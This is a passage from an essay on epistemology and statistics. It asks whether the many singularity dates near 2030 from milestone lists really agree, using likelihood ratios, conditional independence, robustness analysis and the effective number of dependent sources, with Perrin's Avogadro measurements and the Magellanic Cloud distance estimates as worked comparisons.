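Vague wording makes the agreement look stronger even when no date is left out. Of the fourteen endpoints in the table, five fall within ten years of 2030, and two fall between 2040 and 2060. Twelve agree if the claim is only that the singularity comes in the twenty-first century. A writer can start with the close match between 2027 and 2029, widen "near 2030" to "mid-century" to include Kurzweil's 2045, and still call it a single result. But a match within a century is much easier to get by chance than a match within two years.

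### Which dates belong together

Korotayev could object that the table includes results that no one should expect to agree, and that these don't help test whether comparable results do. Economic crises are not evolutionary transitions, and output can grow faster than population without either curve being wrong. Grinchenko fixed his ratio in advance, and Coren may not have fitted an endpoint at all.

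If we keep only fitted endpoints for lists that run from early life to the present, four dates remain: Panov's 2004, Modis's 2021, and Korotayev's 2027 and 2029. They lie within 25 years of each other, while the full table ranges from 1981 to 2140. This much closer agreement is a good objection to treating the whole range as measurement error, but the four dates come from just two lists.

The same rule also excludes von Foerster's date, because population is a different quantity from the rate of milestones. Korotayev counts the population date as support on the grounds that population and the rate of milestones belong to one process. By that reasoning, the output date of 2005 and Johansen and Sornette's 2052 also belong in the comparison. For most of history, output is not very different from population, since economists estimate early output largely by multiplying population by an income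 close to subsistence.

An author can reasonably use either a narrow or a broad rule for which data to include, if they choose it before seeing the dates. A narrow rule leaves two lists whose dates match fairly closely, while a broad one includes more kinds of data but spreads the dates over decades. An author can't reasonably include population data because it gives 2027 and exclude output data because it gives 2005.

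## How much each further agreeing date adds

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its news is true. The second copy would match the first even if the news were false. A different newspaper would be a better check, unless both papers took the story from the same agency.

A second singularity date near 2030 is evidence for a real law only if that date would have been less likely without the law.

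### Likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a finding is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose 80 percent of people with an illness get a rash, and so do 20 percent of people without it. The rash then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the illness. To take a finding into account, multiply the odds by its ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

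If the illness was 50 percent likely before the rash appeared, the odds are now 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Wittgenstein's second copy of the newspaper has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

Suppose that a list gives a singularity date between 2020 and 2050 with probability 0.9 if the real-law explanation is right and 0.6 if the artefact explanation is right. These numbers are invented. The first is below 1 because dating errors could push a list's date outside the window even if the law is real, and the second is high because a list compiled around 2000 tends to give a date in the next few decades anyway. One date in the window is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, times as likely if the law is real, so someone who began at 50 percent would now put the real law at 60 percent.

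If a second list counted as much as the first, the combined ratio would be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, and the probability would rise to 69 percent. Ten such lists would give a ratio of 58 and a probability of 98 percent. Many weak sources can make a very strong case, provided they are independent, so that their ratios can be multiplied.

Multiplying requires *conditional independence*, which means that once we assume a hypothesis, knowing one result doesn't help us predict another. Two thermometers in a garden usually agree because both respond to the temperature. They are normally still conditionally independent, because once we know the temperature, knowing the error in one doesn't help us predict the error in the other. But if both hang in direct sunlight, both will read too high, and their agreement is no longer a sign that they are right.

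Fitelson (2001), in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, describes when two pieces of evidence support a hypothesis independently. They do so if they are conditionally independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Each then adds the same support whether or not we know about the other, and together they support the hypothesis more than either does alone.

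The singularity lists probably fail the second half of that condition. If there is no real law, something else brought Modis's list to a date near 2030, perhaps his own taste or a habit that Panov shared. Learning that the first list landed in the window makes a shared habit more likely, and so makes a second match more likely too.

We can still multiply in that case, but we have to calculate each new probability given the earlier results, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions* explains. Suppose that after one match, the second has probability 0.95 under the real-law explanation and 0.85 under the artefact explanation. The second date's ratio is then only 1.12, and the combined ratio is about 1.7. The second match raises the probability of a real law from 60 percent to 63 percent, instead of to 69 percent.

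### Changing the numbers

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the likelihood ratio after one date and after two.

| Assumption changed | One date | Two dates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Real law: first match 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Real law: second match certain | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Artefact: first match 0.3 instead of 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Artefact: second match 0.6 instead of 0.85 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
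| Artefact: second match 0.95 instead of 0.85 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The strength of the first date as evidence for a real law depends mostly on how often a list would give a date in the window without one. The strength of each later date depends mostly on how likely another match is if an artefact produced the first. The probability of another match under a real law makes little difference, because it is already close to 1.

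For lists from around 2000, 0.85 may even be too low, because Modis's and Panov's lists both end with one milestone in 1950 and another in the 1990s, and those entries nearly fix the date. But Panov's list gave dates from 1987 to 2058, depending on the fitting method and the last entry. This spread makes a match less likely under both explanations, so it has less effect on the ratio.

Dates that miss the window also count as evidence. If a second match has probability 0.95 under the real law and 0.85 under the artefact, a miss has probability 0.05 under the law and 0.15 under the artefact, a ratio of one third. Using Panov's own date of 2004 for the second list, instead of Korotayev's 2027, would lower the total from 1.7 to 0.5. That figure depends heavily on the invented 0.05, but counting only the matches will overstate the evidence for a real law.

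The ratio does not stay at 1.12 as more lists are added, so we can't multiply 1.12 by itself once for each list to reach a large total. Suppose that, if there is no real law, there is an even chance that shared habits pull every list of this kind into the window. If they don't, each list independently has a 20 percent chance of landing there. To favor the case for a real law, suppose also that such a law would certainly bring every list into the window.

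| Lists that all match | Probability under the artefact explanation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 2.00 |

The ratio can never exceed 2, even with a thousand lists. The early matches rule out the possibility that the lists' dates fell in the window separately by luck. The remaining explanations are the real law and the shared habits. Both make the next match certain, so more matches can't help tell them apart, and raising the ratio above 2 would require a different kind of evidence.

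### Ruling out a rival explanation

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) that a new result supports a hypothesis when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results did not. The new result must be very likely if the hypothesis is true and very unlikely if the rival is.

His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water under his microscope. Brown first thought the motion might be peculiar to that plant's unusually large grains, so he tried other pollens, and they moved too. The cause could still have been a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, but he then tried powdered minerals, and these also moved. Eventually the best remaining explanation was that the liquid itself was moving on a scale too small to see.

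Most of these experiments were nearly identical and shared many possible sources of error. Schupbach concludes that methods have to differ in the one respect that a particular rival explanation depends on, but don't have to be very different overall or independent in the usual statistical senses.

By Schupbach's standard, the many differences between Panov's list and Modis's matter only if they rule out a competing explanation for the curve. They rule out Modis's personal taste, but not habits of memory that both men had or the fact that both were writing around 2000.

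Suppose that after seeing Modis's list, someone gives the real law a probability of 30 percent, Modis's taste 30 percent and shared habits 40 percent. Panov's list eliminates the explanation from taste. The other two keep their proportions but must now add up to 100 percent, so the real law rises to 43 percent and shared habits to 57. Both rise by the same factor, so the real law gains no ground on shared habits. A third list from the same period would change neither figure, because it would have nothing left to eliminate.

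The following table applies the same test to other evidence, some of which nobody has collected yet.

| Finding | Rival it would count against | Rival it would leave standing |
|---|---|---|
| Panov's list follows the same curve | one compiler's taste | shared habits and a shared endpoint |
| Another list from after 2000 gives about 2030 | very little | shared habits and a shared endpoint |
| World population since 1700 points to about 2030 | compilers imagined the recent acceleration | rapid growth began with industry |
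| Lists printed around 1800 also give about 2030 | the date follows the year of writing | accidental features of the old lists |
| Events chosen by a rule fixed in advance give about 2030 | authors chose events to fit | bias in the reference works |

A list from 1800 would be valuable even if its events closely resembled Modis's, because it would differ in the year of writing.

Philosophers disagree about how far Schupbach's account extends. Winsberg's *What does robustness teach us in climate science* (2021) argues that an explanatory account is the best way to understand varied evidence about the climate, including agreement between climate models. Harris's *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) examines the limits of such an account for results that come from models. A singularity date is partly such a result, because it comes from fitting an equation. Every hyperbola has a finite endpoint, so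 fitting one to more lists can't test whether an endpoint exists.

There is also a technical dispute about whether independence helps at all. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled an unreliable source as one that answers at random. In their model, several agreeing reports from one source can be better evidence than agreeing reports from separate sources, because a source that answered at random would be unlikely to keep agreeing with itself. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) replaces the random sources with systematically biased ones. Fully independent sources then provide better evidence than fully dependent ones, as most people would expect, but a partial increase in independence still doesn't always help.

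Bias is a better model than random error for milestone lists. A compiler who strongly feels that recent events matter more will produce a date near his own time whenever he tries, so his consistency doesn't show that he is reliable.

### The effective number of sources

The *effective number of sources* is the number of fully independent lists that would carry as much information as the lists we have. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources whose errors are related is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

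In the simplest case, n lists each give a date with the same error variance, σ², and the errors of any two lists have the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the average date is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

An average of m independent dates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

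m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, because averaging more lists reduces the part of the error that differs between them but not the part they share.

| Number of lists | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 15 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.11 |

One of Kurzweil's charts combines fifteen lists. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, all fifteen would be worth less than two independent lists. The second list would add as much as a third of an independent list, and the tenth would add about a fiftieth. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

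We can roughly estimate the combined likelihood ratio by raising the ratio for one list to the power of the effective number of lists. With a ratio of 1.5 per list, fifteen lists would have a combined ratio of about 440 if they were independent, but only 2.1 if their correlation were 0.5.

The formula assumes that every list is equally accurate and that every pair of lists is equally correlated, but the real lists don't meet these conditions. Kurzweil's version of Modis's list is practically the same source as the original, while Panov's list is considerably more independent. The formula also measures information by variance alone, which is enough if the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) but may not be otherwise. Finally, it assumes that there is a date to estimate, so it can show how precisely the lists would determine that date but not whether the date exists.

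Nobody knows ρ either. We could not infer it from a high correlation between the dates, because ρ describes the errors, and measuring an error requires knowing the true value. With economic forecasters, we can compare hundreds of past forecasts with what happened and see whether they tend to be wrong together. We can't do this with the singularity lists, because they all address one question whose answer is unknown.

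The correlation between the dates' errors can't be estimated from their scatter alone, because the expected variance of the scatter, σ²(1 − ρ), depends on both the size of the errors (σ) and their correlation (ρ). Dates that scatter by about ten years could have independent errors of ten years each, or errors of 100 years each with a correlation of 0.99. The average of fifteen dates would be accurate to about three years in the first case and about a hundred in the second.

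### Thirteen ways to count molecules

Scientists have settled at least one famous question, whether atoms exist, through agreement between methods. At the end of the nineteenth century, some scientists still doubted that atoms were real or saw no point in asking, as Jean Perrin recalled in his Nobel lecture. If matter consists of molecules, a fixed amount of any substance, called a mole, contains a fixed number of them, called Avogadro's number (about 6.02 × 10²³). According to a tribute by the Académie des sciences, Perrin thought that only different methods giving the same value for this number could provide the crucial proof of atoms.

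In 1908, Perrin estimated Avogadro's number from how tiny grains suspended in a liquid thin out with height, much as air does. Critics challenged his use of Stokes's formula, which gives the friction on a small sphere in a liquid. According to the Einstein Papers Project's *Brownian Motion*, he checked that the formula held for his particles. His student Chaudesaigues measured how far such grains wander, and his results agreed excellently with Einstein's equation, although an earlier experimenter's results had not.

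Other values of Avogadro's number came from quite different physics. Einstein recalculated it from the viscosity of solutions and got 6.56 × 10²³. The Einstein Papers Project's *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions* describes this as close to the values from the theory of gases and from the radiation of hot bodies. Jacques Bancelin got 7.0 × 10²³ from sugar solutions. By Schupbach's count, Perrin eventually cited thirteen methods.

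These results weren't very precise. Einstein's value is 9 percent above the modern one, and Bancelin's is 16 percent above. They were persuasive because they could have differed enormously. A mistake about the friction on a grain in water would not obviously affect an estimate based on the light from a furnace. And if matter were continuous, there would be no reason for sugar water and a furnace to give the same number.

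Suppose that if atoms did not exist, a new method could have given any value across ten powers of ten, a range invented here for illustration. The chance of it landing within a factor of 1.2 of the first value would be about 1.6 percent, so a match would have a likelihood ratio of about 60. With a likelihood ratio of 1.12 each, it would take 37 further singularity dates to equal one such match, even if each date added as much evidence as the one before.

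### Distances that agreed too well

Astronomers use the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near the Milky Way, to calibrate distances to much farther galaxies. Before 2001, published estimates of its distance ranged from about 136,000 to 188,000 light-years. That year, a large project using the Hubble Space Telescope adopted a value of roughly 163,000 light-years, with an uncertainty of about 5 percent, and later measurements suddenly agreed with that value.

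Schaefer (2007), in *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance*, found that the measurements published after the change agreed too well. Of the 31 measurements, 21 were within half their own stated error of the Hubble project's value. Normally distributed errors would have put about 12 that close, with about a 0.2 percent chance of a departure this large.

Schaefer examined the papers and judged 29 of the 31 to be completely independent. He blamed a bandwagon effect, in which researchers look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted one. He also pointed out that distances to the neighbouring Small Magellanic Cloud, which the Hubble project had not covered, didn't cluster in the same way. That comparison is fairly weak evidence, since only five of those distances came after the change.

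de Grijs, Wicker and Bono (2014), in *Clustering of Local Group distances*, disagreed after compiling 233 distances. They thought strong publication bias was unlikely to be the main cause, and found that the measurements were far less independent than they seemed. Many of the papers that used Cepheids, a type of pulsating star, took them from the same public catalogue and calibrated them in similar ways. Of 18 papers using another type of pulsating star, seven relied wholly or partly on one sample.

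Even specialists who could read the published papers disagreed about how independent the measurements were, so any value of ρ for the milestone lists would be a much rougher guess.

The earlier papers exaggerated how much separate support the accepted distance had, but the distance turned out to be about right. In *A distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud*, Pietrzyński, Graczyk and colleagues (2019) used 20 pairs of stars that eclipse each other. They worked out each star's true size from its orbit and eclipses, and its apparent size from its brightness and colour, then combined the two to get the distance. They calibrated the method with directly measured widths of 41 nearby stars instead of with pulsating stars. Their result was about 162,000 light-years, within roughly 1 percent of the value the earlier papers had clustered around.

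### Where the singularity dates belong

The best argument for treating the singularity dates as nearly as independent as Perrin's results is that Modis and Panov had no expected date to match when they made their lists. The astronomers knew which distance their colleagues expected, but Panov hadn't seen Modis's list, and neither man had tried the equation that later gave 2029 and 2027. World population since 1700 also gives a date near 2030. Two separately compiled lists and a series of censuses are arguably more varied than a set of papers based on one star catalogue.

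The two dates arguably belong near the Magellanic distances because the lists share the entries that determine the result. Their last two milestones play much the same role as the common catalogue of Cepheids, and Korotayev fitted both lists himself with one equation. The dates are also closer than their errors would suggest. Panov gave his calculation an error of 15 years. Two independent dates with errors of that size would fall within two years of each other only about one time in thirteen, even if both estimated the same real endpoint. With only two dates, the close match could easily be luck, but it gives no extra support to a real law, which wouldn't predict such a close match either.

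The second argument seems stronger to me as a matter of evidence, because what Korotayev wants to establish is closer to what Perrin established.

 

Nobody doubted that the Large Magellanic Cloud was some distance away, so shared errors could only make astronomers overconfident about the figure. Perrin had to show that molecules existed, and the agreement between his methods could show this because the rival view gave no reason to expect it. Korotayev also needs agreement to show that history follows a curve with an endpoint, but the artefact explanation already predicts that two lists from around 2000 will give similar dates.

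The astronomers could also check their clustered value using a method with different sources of error. The nearest equivalent for the singularity dates is population, but it provides a check on only the last three centuries.
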